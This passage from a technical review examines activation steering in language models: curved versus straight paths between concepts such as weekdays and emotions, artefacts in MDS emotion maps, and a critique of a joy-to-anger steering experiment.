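with t running from 0 to 1. Halfway from Monday to Wednesday, the straight path reaches the average of the Monday and Wednesday activations. The curved path averages the two positions instead, which brings it to about Tuesday's centroid. Wurgaft and colleagues used activation replacement at 50 points along each path.

To judge the results, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary outputs. They treated each output as a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two outputs p and q with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities:

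d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

The average outputs for the seven weekdays form a loop because the model gives some probability to the days next to its answer. This loop describes what the model does without steering, so it provides a standard for judging how natural a steered output is.

Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations predicted output distances less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. These comparisons involve no intervention, so they are still descriptive.

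Steering showed a similar difference. Probability moved from each day to the next in order on the curved path, but jumped between days that aren't adjacent on the straight one. Near the middle of the straight path, words that weren't answers sometimes had more probability than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the same problem on a straight path from Monday to Friday. Goodfire accepts that straight steering works when the concept lies on a straight line.

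Wurgaft and colleagues summarised each path by its output energy, the total distance of its 50 outputs from the curve of ordinary outputs. For this they used a measure related to the Hellinger distance,

D(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is 0 when two outputs are identical. Lower energy means more natural outputs. Energy on the curved path was lower by a factor of 2.8 on average.

They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a sequence of outputs along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search began with a straight path and adjusted it until the outputs matched. The resulting path bent towards the activation curve, although the search did not reward this. The R² values in the table measure how closely the path followed the curve compared with a straight line, with 1 being a perfect match.

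| Task | Output energy, curved path | Output energy, straight path | R², path found from outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Some agreement in the reverse test is unsurprising, because Wednesday's centroid is an obvious place to look for an activation that makes the model answer Wednesday. But many activations could produce the same answer, so the search could have found a path far from the curve. With ages, the path followed the curve only loosely.

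### Whether the curve made the difference

The energy comparison has a confound. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers in the activation on the straight path. On the curved path, they replaced only the activation's 64 main components and kept the rest from the original question. Keeping more of the original activation may make the output more natural regardless of the path's shape.

Oozeer and colleagues removed this difference by replacing the same 64 components on both paths, and the curve's advantage almost disappeared. On their scale, the energy for weekdays was 0.1011 on the curved path and 0.1014 on the straight one. The curve did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages.

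Their result also has problems. A weekday was the model's most probable answer at only about 5 percent of the points on the curved path, which doesn't fit the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found with nominally the same method. If steering hardly works, we can learn little from comparing the paths. For months and ages, though, the target was the most probable answer at the end of both paths, and the straight path still had slightly lower energy. The factor of 2.8 is therefore a doubtful estimate of what curvature alone contributes.

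The reverse test is better evidence for the curve. The path found from the outputs and the straight line used for comparison both stay within the same 64 components, so the amount of activation replaced can't explain why one fits the curve better. But the test doesn't measure how much a user would gain by steering along the curve.

### From weekdays to emotions

Wurgaft and colleagues tested no emotions, and they measured only the model's probabilities for the next token rather than scoring passages of text. They could check the whole output at every step because a question about weekdays has only seven possible answers. There is no such list for an angry letter, and its anger may show only over several sentences. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the structure of more abstract concepts, such as persuasion, will probably show less directly in outputs.

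The number of dimensions is a smaller obstacle. In another experiment, the model read long sequences of words that followed a random walk on a hidden five-by-five grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to the activations and could move the model's predictions sideways while barely moving them up or down, and vice versa. The equivalent for emotions would be changing valence while holding arousal fixed.

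A harder problem is that their method requires knowing the shape in advance. Everyone agrees that Tuesday follows Monday and that the week repeats, but nobody knows the corresponding facts about emotions in a language model. Closing the curve assumes something like a circle, while leaving it open with neutral in the middle assumes something like a V. Surprise and curiosity, which can be pleasant or unpleasant, have no obvious place in the sequence.

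The method of Oozeer and colleagues needs no labelled centroids and no prior choice of loop or line. It starts from many activations and the outputs they lead to. A small network, the encoder, learns to give each activation a new set of coordinates in which the distance between two activations matches the Hellinger distance between their outputs. A search then looks for the path with the smallest total length

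L = Σₖ √(‖J Δₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖²)

where Δₖ is the k-th step through activation space, J describes how the new coordinates change at that point, and ε is a small constant. A step costs a lot if it changes the output a lot, and very little if it leaves the output alone. The path therefore takes the model from one answer to another with as little total change in output as possible.

The method still needs a list of the relevant words, such as the seven weekdays. For emotions, a researcher could have the model complete "He feels" and use a list of emotion words, but the probabilities would then apply to the next word, not to the tone of a passage.

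The results were mixed. This path had about a twelfth of the energy of the better of the two simpler paths on weekdays and less than half on months, but about one and a half times as much on letters and nearly three times as much on ages. It also passed through only 14 percent of the ages between its endpoints, while the curve through labelled centroids passed through 95 percent. The smallest change in output from one age to another doesn't have to pass through the ages in between. For the same reason, a path from joy to anger might never pass through neutral.

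The good results on weekdays and months may also be partly due to the amount of activation replaced. The new method overwrote all 4,096 numbers, while the simpler paths changed only 64 components. Versions of the method that worked within the 64 components didn't steer the model at all. Oozeer and colleagues say one of the most direct next tests is a straight path that replaces the full activation. Without that test, the benefit of the route remains unknown. As a check, they compared their weekday paths with paths from an exact calculation of how activations affect outputs, and the two differed by only 0.2 percent of the distance between endpoints. But both searches started from the straight line, so they would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

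### The midpoint between joy and anger

Steering along a straight path can get one property of the output right and another wrong. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of this in a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. The starting activations gave predictions with a mean of 300 and a spread of 100. Steering straight towards the activations for a mean of 700 and the same spread moved the mean through 500, but the predictions there were much too spread out. Similarly, steering straight from joy to anger might change valence as intended but produce the wrong level of arousal along the way.

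Simple coordinates show how far the predictions diverge. Suppose that valence and arousal both have 0 in the middle of their scales, and that a smooth version of the V follows

arousal = valence²

If joy has a valence of 0.8 and anger has a valence of −0.8, both have an arousal of 0.64. Arousal stays at 0.64 along the straight line between them.

The example circle has radius 1 and is centred on (0, 0), with joy at 40 degrees and anger at 140. Coordinates here and in the table give valence first, then arousal. Joy is at (0.77, 0.64) and anger at (−0.77, 0.64), almost the same endpoints as on the V. The shorter arc between them passes through 90 degrees, where valence is 0 and arousal is 1.

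| Point on the path | Along the V | Straight line | Along the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.80, 0.64 | 0.77, 0.64 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.40, 0.16 | 0.40, 0.64 | 0.42, 0.91 |
| Halfway | 0, 0 | 0, 0.64 | 0, 1 |
| Three quarters | −0.40, 0.16 | −0.40, 0.64 | −0.42, 0.91 |
| Anger | −0.80, 0.64 | −0.80, 0.64 | −0.77, 0.64 |

The exact numbers depend on the coordinates chosen, and zero arousal may not mean the same thing in both layouts, so the direction in which arousal changes is a safer prediction. Arousal should fall along the V, stay level along the straight line and rise along the circle.

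Choi and Weber's V and Sun and colleagues' circle therefore imply different paths, and neither is straight. Even if steering should follow the fitted shape, researchers would still have to choose between the V, which passes through calm, neutral text, and the circle, which passes through text more agitated than either endpoint.

The geodesic ratios don't distinguish between the V and the circle in this example. Along the V, the path from joy to anger is about 1.33 times as long as the straight line, and along the circle it is about 1.14 times as long. Both values lie within the range that Choi and Weber found in Gemma.

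Steering could settle the question if a researcher ran all three routes in the same model between the same two centroids. A curve through the joy, neutral and anger centroids would serve as the V. The researcher could make the circle by adding a temporary rise in arousal to the straight path, using the valence and arousal axes. Neutral text at the midpoint of the V would be weak evidence for the V, because that route passes through the neutral centroid by design. The midpoints of the straight path and the circle would be more informative. If the text at either one were fluent and agitated but not clearly pleasant or unpleasant, such as a description of surprise, it would mean that the model can use a region the V leaves empty. Garbled text at both, with fluent text all along the V, would favour the V.

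## The case that steering leaves the fitted shape untested

Adding the joy vector makes a model's text more cheerful wherever the vectors for other emotions lie, so steering towards joy works whether or not the emotions form a circle or a V. A sceptic can therefore accept every successful steering result and still doubt the fitted shape.

The fits are also open to doubt because the methods that make the maps can bend a straight arrangement into a curve, and because a fit score means little without knowing what a shapeless arrangement would score. Statisticians have studied the bending in detail, though not for emotions. Researchers who steer emotions tend to interpret their results more favourably. Choi and Weber, for example, take their steering experiment as evidence that the geometry is "functionally meaningful".

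### Steering works for any classes a model separates

Let μ₀ be the neutral centroid and μₖ the centroid of emotion k. Suppose the model's later layers turn an activation h into a score for that emotion,

sₖ(h) = aₖ · h + bₖ

for some fixed vector aₖ and number bₖ. Adding α(μₖ − μ₀) to the activation raises the score by

α aₖ · (μₖ − μ₀)

This is positive whenever the emotion scores higher at its own centroid than at the neutral one. No other centroid appears in the formula, so the push would have the same effect whether the remaining emotions lay on a circle, on a V, or all at equal distances from one another, which has no two-dimensional shape. By the same reasoning, if a model separates texts about cooking, football and tax law, and uses the difference when it writes, vectors between the centroids of those topics should steer it too.

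Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, steered with a trained network instead of a fixed vector. They took neutral sentences and versions rewritten to express different emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and found the main directions of variation with a method equivalent to PCA. At selected layers, a small network takes an activation's coordinates along the top 40 directions, computes a shift, and adds it to the activation. They trained a separate network for each target emotion.

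The training rewarded each network for making the model name the target emotion when asked to classify a text. It also penalised large changes to the model's final activations, to preserve the text's meaning. Reichman and colleagues then measured how often the model named the target emotion. On English datasets, the average rate rose from 9 to 83 percent in Llama 3.1-8B, from 11 to 91 percent in OLMo 2, and from 10 to 91 percent in Ministral.

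The effects are large, but the test measures what the training rewarded. A flexible network could learn to produce the word "anger" from many arrangements of the emotions. Reichman and colleagues also varied the number of directions for three combinations of emotion and dataset. The table gives the percentage of texts that the model assigned to the target emotion after steering.

| Directions used | Sadness | Anger | Fear |
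|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.4 | 29.3 |
| 15 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 93.2 | 99.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 94.2 | 99.2 | 30.3 |

A network can ignore directions it doesn't need, so if the emotional geometry determined success, extra directions should do little harm. The erratic results suggest that much depended on how each training run went. The training objective also mattered a great deal. When it required only a small gap between the target emotion and the others, the rates were 31.2, 29.3 and 4.0 percent. With a large gap, they were 99.6, 100 and 100 percent. The paper doesn't test the method with 40 random directions in place of the emotional ones, which would show whether the emotional subspace was needed at all.

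Steering can also work well when the geometry is badly distorted. Reichman and colleagues compared distances in human-written text with distances in their synthetic sentences, and found severe distortion in about half of the layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2. They note that OLMo 2 nevertheless had the largest average gain from steering. This isn't a failure by their own standard, because they say their claims concern the directions of emotions and not exact distances.

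In Llama 3.1-8B, the first component of their map resembles valence, the second resembles dominance (a sense of control), and arousal may be the fourth. The map isn't a circle or a V of valence and arousal, whereas Sun and colleagues found a circle in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two descriptions may be compatible, because Sun and colleagues built their arousal axis from several components, but successful steering can't show which is correct.

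Sun and colleagues steered at 12 angles around the plane, which is a better reply to the sceptic because it tests more than a single vector. However, the circle in that experiment is made up of steering directions. If the text's valence and arousal each respond to their own axis, steering at angle θ changes valence in proportion to cos θ and arousal in proportion to sin θ, whether the 27 emotions lie on a ring, fill a disc or form a V.

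Three of their nine random control directions lie inside the valence-arousal plane, and even these had little effect on refusals or on agreement with users. A random direction in the plane usually has sizeable valence and arousal components, so steering along these three should have had a clear effect if a model's position in the plane controlled its behaviour. The result may depend on which three directions they drew.

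Steering rules out the possibility that the model separates emotions in its activations but never uses that separation when it writes. This is useful to know, but it would hold whether the emotions were arranged in a circle, a V or no particular shape.

### How a fitting method can bend a line

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, showed how MDS can turn a straight line into a curve. They took 401 members of the United States House of Representatives and measured the distance d between two members as, roughly, the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. They then replaced each distance with

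1 − exp(−d)

which is almost equal to d when d is small but levels off towards 1 when d is large. MDS produced two horseshoes, one for each party.

To explain the horseshoes, Diaconis and colleagues analysed imaginary legislators spaced evenly along a line. MDS recovers the line from exact distances but produces a horseshoe from the compressed distances, because it has to bend the line to place the ends closer together than they really are.

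Ecologists often see this effect when they compare samples along a gradient, such as soils of increasing acidity. *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses* distinguishes a horseshoe, whose ends curl towards each other, from an arch, whose ends don't. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* attributes the horseshoe to distance measures that reach their maximum once two samples have nothing in common.

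Classifier accuracy, the distance in Choi and Weber's main analysis, has a similar limit because it can't exceed 1. Suppose classifiers separate negative from neutral text with an accuracy of 0.90, neutral from positive with 0.90, and negative from positive with 0.95. If neutral lay halfway along a straight line, the distance from negative to positive would have to be 1.80. The three distances force a triangle instead, with neutral at a height of

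√(0.90² − 0.475²) ≈ 0.76

above the side that joins negative and positive. The angle at neutral is about 64 degrees. With the third side left undrawn, this is a V with neutral at the vertex.

When accuracy is used as the distance, three emotions that classifiers can tell apart can never lie on a straight line, because any two accuracies above 0.5 add up to more than 1, the largest possible distance. Choi and Weber also tried 2 × accuracy − 1 as the distance, which gives 0 for guessing. Even then, neutral can't lie halfway between two other emotions if classifiers tell it apart from each of them with accuracy above 0.75.

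A simple model shows how little the angle on the map depends on the angle in the activations. Suppose each emotion's activations form a round cloud of the same size, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best classifier for two clouds whose centres are a distance d apart has accuracy

Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If negative, neutral and positive lie evenly along a straight line and neighbours are separable at 0.90, doubling the distance gives an accuracy of 0.995 for negative and positive. MDS then draws a V with an angle of 67 degrees, though the activations aren't bent at all. In the same model, an accuracy of 0.95 means that the activations really do bend, with an angle of about 80 degrees at neutral. MDS draws that V at 64 degrees. A straight line and a sharp bend in the activations produce almost the same picture.

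This problem is especially serious for Gemma, because its average accuracy is above 0.9 at every layer. If all 20 emotions were equally far apart, their variation would spread evenly over 19 dimensions, and any two-dimensional picture would show only about a tenth of it. Choi and Weber estimated about 17 dimensions, so most of the variation in their table is close to what they would get if the emotions were all distinguishable but had no other structure. The small differences between accuracies do carry information, since pleasant and unpleasant emotions form separate groups. But a straight valence axis would also produce those groups, and put neutral at the vertex, if the measure had a ceiling. The same ceiling applies to the V that Choi and Weber found in brain recordings, because they used classifier accuracies there too.

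A match with human ratings may not rule out the artefact. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* describes how correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA, can create a second axis by folding the first. The method requires the second axis to be uncorrelated with the first. If valence v runs symmetrically from −1 to 1, its absolute value |v| is uncorrelated with v, and plotting |v| against v gives a V. People often rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant words as more arousing, so a folded valence axis would correlate with arousal ratings even if the model didn't represent arousal. Something similar could happen in MDS, and Choi and Weber's shuffled-label test would still find a significant match.

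### What the cosine check excludes

Choi and Weber's best reply is their second map, which uses the angles between centroids instead of classifiers. The distance between emotions i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(h̄ᵢ, h̄ⱼ)

where h̄ᵢ and h̄ⱼ are the two centroids. For a small angle θ between centroids, this distance is approximately θ²/2, so doubling the angle multiplies the distance by four. Large distances are therefore exaggerated, which is the opposite of what accuracy does to them. If three centroids lay at angles of 0, θ and 2θ in one plane, their distances would be in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, and MDS would put them on a line. If a clear V survived in this map, compression of large distances would be a poor explanation for it.

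The clusters and the match with human ratings both survive in the cosine map, so the grouping of emotions isn't a product of the classifiers. This doesn't establish the V, because a straight valence axis could also produce clusters and perhaps a significant match. Maps made with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together, also showed fairly coherent positive, neutral and negative groups. But UMAP started from the same accuracies, so it doesn't remove the ceiling.

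*Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports simulated data in which a horseshoe-like curve appears in a PCA plot although the distances don't level off. Levelling off is therefore not the only cause of such curves, and using a distance without a ceiling may not be enough to rule out an artefact. This doesn't show that Choi and Weber's V is an artefact.

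A researcher could measure the angle at neutral without the map by subtracting the neutral centroid from the joy and anger centroids and calculating the angle between the two resulting vectors. An angle near 180 degrees would mean that the three centroids are almost in a line, and a much smaller angle would mean a real bend. The bend might still have nothing to do with arousal, since joy and anger differ from neutral in many ways, but it wouldn't come from MDS.

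### A fit score needs a comparison

The circularity score is the mean distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. Sun and colleagues don't say what score a shapeless arrangement would get. An evenly filled disc is a useful comparison because it has no ring. For a disc of radius R, the mean distance is 2R/3 and the standard deviation is R/√18, so the score is √8, or about 2.83.

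The next table adds other arrangements, including Llama's ratings of the 27 emotion words, with a circle fitted to them by the same method.

| Arrangement | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Round cloud with a normal distribution | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-14B emotion vectors | 2.76 |
| Evenly filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B emotion vectors | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1-8B emotion vectors | 4.08 |
| Llama's ratings of the 27 words | about 5.7 |
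| Right-angled V with evenly filled arms | 9.1 |

With only 27 points, a random sample from the disc would typically score within about half a point of 2.83, so both Qwen scores are about what a disc would produce. All three models score higher than the normal cloud, which suggests that their emotions are less crowded around the middle. Llama's score is high enough to suggest a shape more ring-like than a disc, but this evidence is weaker if the score comes from the model's most circular layer.

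A higher score wouldn't necessarily favour the circle over the V. The circle that best fits a right-angled V is centred midway between its tips. The vertex and both tips are equally far from that centre, and the middle of each arm is 0.71 times as far. Distances from the centre therefore vary little, and the V scores more than twice as high as Llama's emotions. Two tight clusters at opposite ends of a line would score higher still, because both are the same distance from the midpoint. To show a ring, a researcher would also have to check that the emotions are spread all the way around it.

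The ratings in the table matter because they helped to create the circle. If zₑ is the row of PCA coordinates for emotion e, its position on the valence axis is

(zₑ · β_V) / ‖β_V‖

plus a constant. The numerator is the valence rating that the regression predicts for that emotion. The same is true of arousal, apart from the adjustment that puts the axes at right angles. The plotted circle is therefore close to a plot of predicted ratings, rescaled along each axis. Those predictions correlate closely with the actual ratings, so it isn't surprising that the plot inherits some of their layout.

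Sun and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the regression aligns the axes with the ratings by construction, but that a circle is "not strictly guaranteed by the method" because the ratings describe words while the vectors come from whole comments. That's a fair reply, but its strength depends on how freely the regression could fit ratings unrelated to the vectors. Sun and colleagues could measure this by repeatedly shuffling the 27 pairs of ratings among the emotions, refitting the axes, and scoring the resulting circle. Scores usually near 4 would mean that the activations contribute little to the circle, while much lower scores would mean that they contribute more.

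Choi and Weber did run a comparison of this kind on the dimensions of their map, measuring how far the largest stands out from the second largest before and after shuffling the distances. The first dimension stood out significantly in 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. They interpret it as a valence-like axis and find no definite number of dimensions beyond it. This supports a line more clearly than a V, which needs a second dimension.

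### Results that would count against each shape

Neither shape is beyond testing. Each one makes predictions about emotions and regions of activation space that played no part in the fit.

| Test | Would count against the V | Would count against the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Text at intermediate points | Fluent, agitated text of neutral valence between the two tips | Ordinary, fluent text throughout the inside of the ring |
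| Emotions left out of the fit | Centroids far from both arms | Calm emotions that miss the lower half of the ring |
| Mild emotions | Gaps between neutral and the strong emotions | Mild emotions that fill the inside of the ring |

Testing intermediate points requires activation replacement. If the model produced fluent text with its activations set to points inside the ring, this would show that it can use the whole disc and that the ring comes from a list of mostly strong emotions. It wouldn't refute Russell's two dimensions, since his circle has a meaningful centre.

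The position of neutral would test the fitted shape without any steering. Neutral is at the lowest point of the V, but it should be near the centre of the circle. Sun and colleagues fitted their circle to the 27 emotions without neutral, but they subtracted the neutral centroid from every vector, so neutral's own vector is zero and its place in the plane is easy to calculate.

Some emotions left out of the fit could already be used to test it. Gemma's map omits eight GoEmotions labels because each had fewer than 100 correct answers. Choi and Weber had 95 correct examples of caring, 88 of desire, 60 of embarrassment, 58 of remorse, 55 of relief, 37 of nervousness and 36 of pride, and they list none of grief. Centroids from so few examples would be noisy, but relief and caring should still fall on the positive arm if the V is right.

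Leaving these emotions out may also have made the V look emptier or cleaner than it is. In the Llama ratings collected by Sun and colleagues, the eight missing emotions have an average arousal of 0.40, against 0.56 for the remaining 19, so they include several of the milder emotions that should fill the V's arms. The circle has a larger gap in its calm half, where contentment, serenity and boredom would be better tests than another strong emotion.

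Steering can test predictions about these emotions too. A researcher could fit the curve without relief, use human ratings to predict where relief should lie on it, replace an activation with that point, and ask readers which emotion the generated text expresses. If readers chose relief more often for that point than for nearby points off the curve, this would be evidence for the curve that steering with the relief vector alone can't provide. Asking readers also avoids relying on the model's probability of producing the word "relief", since steering might change vocabulary more than affect.

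Testing mild emotions is the best way to distinguish a V from three separate clusters. Negative, neutral and positive clusters form a triangle, and on a plot two of its sides look like arms whether or not anything lies along them. If the negative arm is real, annoyance should be between neutral and anger, and moving an activation gradually from neutral towards anger should produce irritated text before furious text. If the text stayed neutral and then suddenly became furious, or became incoherent on the way, the arm would probably be empty.

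Emotions with weak valence but high arousal fit the V less well. Of the 27 words, Llama rated surprise and realization closest to neutral valence, at −0.30 each. The V implies low arousal for both, but Llama rated their arousal at 0.78 and 0.65, above the average of 0.51. These are word ratings, not positions in activation space, so they don't refute the V that Choi and Weber found. They do make surprise a good emotion to test, and Gemma classified 318 surprised comments correctly, more than it did for joy.

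## Whether the route between two emotions changes the text

Choi and Weber tried to compare two routes between joy and anger in freely written text. The first pushed straight from one emotion to the other. They meant the second to follow the V through neutral, and expected it to make the text more coherent. It didn't, but this is only weak evidence against the V, because the two conditions differed much less than described.

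### Direct and neutral-first steering

They steered LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct with the prompt "Write one sentence.", which has no emotional content. Each steering vector came from a classifier trained to tell two emotions apart and was scaled to length 1. They added the vectors with a strength of 1.0 at every token position in the three layers where the joy-anger classifier's accuracy rose most sharply from the previous layer. Steering a large share of the model's 80 layers always produced incoherent text.

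Direct steering towards joy used the vector from anger to joy. Neutral-first steering towards joy used two vectors, one from anger to neutral and one from neutral to joy. The two anger conditions were the same, with joy and anger swapped.

The model wrote 20 sentences in each of the four conditions. Three people rated all 80 for valence and coherence without knowing which condition each sentence came from. Both scales ran from 1 to 10, with 5 as neutral valence. The raters agreed closely, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.94 for valence and 0.86 for coherence. Choi and Weber also counted how many words were recognisable English, and how many of those were expletives.

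| Condition | Valence | Coherence | Recognisable words | Expletives among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, towards joy | 7.88 | 8.68 | 100% | 0% |
| Neutral-first, towards joy | 6.70 | 8.22 | 99% | 0% |
| Direct, towards anger | 1.07 | 2.47 | 46% | 41% |
| Neutral-first, towards anger | 1.08 | 2.40 | 53% | 43% |

The direction of steering had a very large effect. No rater scored an anger sentence above 3 for valence or a joy sentence below 3. These ratings are useful evidence for straight directions because Sun and colleagues had relied on automatic scorers.

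The choice of route had much less effect. Neutral-first steering raised the share of recognisable words in the anger condition by 7 percentage points, but the standard error was about 5 points, and the raters found the text no more coherent. It also made the joy sentences less pleasant by 1.18 points, about twice the standard error. Choi and Weber call the idea of routing through neutral "suggestive but inconclusive".

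The anger half of the comparison had almost no room to show an effect on valence, because nearly every sentence got the lowest possible rating. The averages were 1.07 and 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1.

### Two added vectors make one push

Suppose a researcher adds two vectors, v₁ and v₂, to an activation at the same layer. The result is

h + αv₁ + αv₂ = h + α(v₁ + v₂)

The order in which the vectors are added makes no difference, because the later layers receive only the sum. The model never continues from h + αv₁, the supposed stop at neutral, so it generates no text from that point.

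With vectors between centroids, the two conditions would be identical. If J, N and A are the centroids of joy, neutral and anger, going from joy to neutral and then to anger gives

(N − J) + (A − N) = A − J

which is the direct vector. The conditions in the experiment could differ only because the vectors came from classifiers and had been scaled to length 1. For two unit vectors at an angle φ to each other, the length of the sum is

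‖v₁ + v₂‖ = 2 cos(φ/2)

The table compares the neutral-first push with the direct vector, which always has length 1, for the case where the classifier vectors point from centroid to centroid. They would do so if each emotion's activations formed a round cloud of the same size.

| Angle of the V at neutral | Angle between the two vectors | Length of the neutral-first push |
|---|---|---|
| 180° (a straight line) | 0° | 2.00 |
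| 120° | 60° | 1.73 |
| 90° | 90° | 1.41 |
| 60° | 120° | 1.00 |
| 30° | 150° | 0.52 |

If joy and anger are also equally far from neutral, the sum points in the same direction as the direct vector, so neutral-first steering is direct steering at a different strength. Real classifier vectors won't fit these assumptions exactly, so the two methods probably differed somewhat in direction too.

A difference in steering strength could easily be mistaken for an effect of the route. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers steered with a direction for joy that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations. When they raised the strength to 12, the judges labelled the text nostalgic instead of joyful. The drop in valence from 7.88 to 6.70 might likewise have happened only because the combined push was weaker or pointed slightly away from joy.

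Choi and Weber write that they applied the two vectors "in succession" but don't explain how they combined them or whether they rescaled the sum. They might have added one vector at an earlier layer and the other at a later one. Order could then matter, because the layers in between would transform the effect of the first vector before the second was added. The model would still generate each sentence under a single fixed combination of vectors, with no text from intermediate points on the route.

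They describe the steering as a constant bias applied throughout generation. They could also have created a route over time by switching vectors partway through a sentence.

### Starting from neutral

A route from joy to anger has to start at joy, but the prompt "Write one sentence." presumably puts the model near neutral. A push from joy towards neutral therefore moves it past neutral, away from joy.

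In the earlier example coordinates for valence and arousal, joy is at (0.8, 0.64), anger at (−0.8, 0.64) and neutral at (0, 0). Starting from neutral, the step from joy to neutral leads to (−0.8, −0.64), which is unpleasant and calmer than neutral. Adding the step from neutral to anger leads to (−1.6, 0), which is twice as unpleasant as anger but has the arousal of neutral text. The direct vector leads to the same point, so neither condition follows the V from joy through neutral to anger or stops at anger.

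The raters didn't score arousal, the property that distinguishes the possible routes halfway between joy and anger. Every sentence was also generated with the full steering push, so there was no halfway text to score.

### The missing comparisons

The four conditions did not include an unsteered model. A chat model's ordinary answer to "Write one sentence." might already be mildly pleasant, with a valence of 6 or 7. Steering towards joy would then have changed the text only a little, which would help explain why it stayed so coherent.

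The experiment also didn't test a push in an unrelated direction, so we can't tell how much of the damage any vector of length 1 would have caused. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) includes this kind of control, comparing directions for joy, anger and calm with directions for ocean, bread and music, all scaled to the same length. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a model that generates speech. Four random vectors left the emotion of the speech almost unchanged, while emotion vectors of the same length changed both the emotion and the number of words that came out wrong.

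The speech result suggests that damage doesn't depend only on the length of the push. A model may respond strongly to a push along an emotion direction and hardly at all to an equally long push in a direction it doesn't use. If LLaMA is more sensitive to pushes towards anger than towards joy, a strength that is moderate for joy could be excessive for anger.

### Why the angry text fell apart

Choi and Weber offer two explanations for the garbled profanity. One is that the push took the activations off the V and into a region that the model's later layers can't decode. The other is that post-training, in which developers use human feedback to make a model helpful and polite, has reduced its capacity for negative emotion. The push may also have been too strong.

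Leaving the V doesn't explain why steering towards joy and towards anger had such different results. The two direct vectors are exact opposites of equal length, so in the example coordinates the push towards joy ends at (1.6, 0), just as far from the V as the push towards anger. If the V is symmetric, both pushes should do equal damage. The explanation works only if the model starts closer to joy or the pleasant arm extends further, and the experiment tested neither possibility.

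Post-training would explain the asymmetry, but it can't have made fluent anger impossible, because other instruction-tuned models produce it under steering. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote coherent, furious messages in tests by Sofroniew and colleagues. Repeating the experiment on the version of LLaMA-3-70B without instruction tuning would show how much post-training contributes.

There is better evidence that strength matters. When Sun and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model towards unpleasant text, always in the same direction, its output stayed almost entirely normal at moderate strengths and broke down at the highest. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that emotional intensity rose steadily with strength and that the text didn't become repetitive or incoherent even at higher strengths, although its meaning drifted. Steering in a straight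 line can evidently produce fluent emotional text over some range of strengths.

A strength of 1.0 could be inside or outside that range, because a vector of length 1 is a large change to a short activation and a small change to a long one. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found that activation length grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and at different rates even within one family of models. *The Pain Axis* (2026) found that its steering vector was about a tenth as long as the activations in the layer the vector came from. The paper judged this too small to have any effect there and added the vector at an earlier layer.

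Choi and Weber kept the strength fixed to steer every condition equally strongly, and they don't claim that 1.0 is the best value. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), the strength is a fraction of the activation's length, and the researchers chose the largest fraction that kept each model's text coherent and detectably changed its valence. Lowering the strength in the same way would be the easiest next step for the anger condition. If fluent angry sentences appeared at 0.3 or 0.5, the V would not be needed to explain the collapse at 1.0.

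Excessive strength and leaving the usual region of activations are compatible explanations, since a push that is too long is one way to leave that region. The V adds the more specific prediction that the damage depends on where the push leads as well as how far it goes. Testing this requires comparing pushes of the same length, some ending on the V and others off it.

The experiment's fairly strong penalty on words the model had already written may have made the collapse worse. A model pushed towards a small stock of expletives would soon use most of them, and the penalty would then make stranger tokens more likely. The penalty can't be the whole cause, because the joy sentences stayed coherent under it.

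The coherence scores also exclude text that an automatic filter removed before rating, including sentences of the wrong length and sentences with token errors. If the filter rejected more sentences in one anger condition than in the other, the raters compared the remaining sentences rather than the model's typical output.

### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* introduces a method that bends the push itself. It uses kernel PCA, a version of PCA that can find curved patterns. The kernel is a formula for the similarity between two activations x and y, here

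k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ

with p equal to 2 or 3 and γ a constant. With p = 2, this has the same effect as giving every activation extra coordinates for the squares and products of its original ones, and then running ordinary PCA in that larger feature space. A straight step in the feature space generally becomes a curved one back in activation space.

The method converts an activation h into 20 feature coordinates, φ(h). It averages these coordinates over neutral responses and over responses with the target trait, then moves φ(h) by a step of size α along ẑ, the unit vector pointing from the neutral average to the trait average. An approximate inverse, φ⁻¹, converts the result back into an activation.

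Twenty coordinates can't hold everything in an activation, so the conversion loses information about the topic and the sentence so far. The method therefore measures what a round trip without any steering would lose,

r = h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))

and adds this residual back at the end:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αẑ) + r

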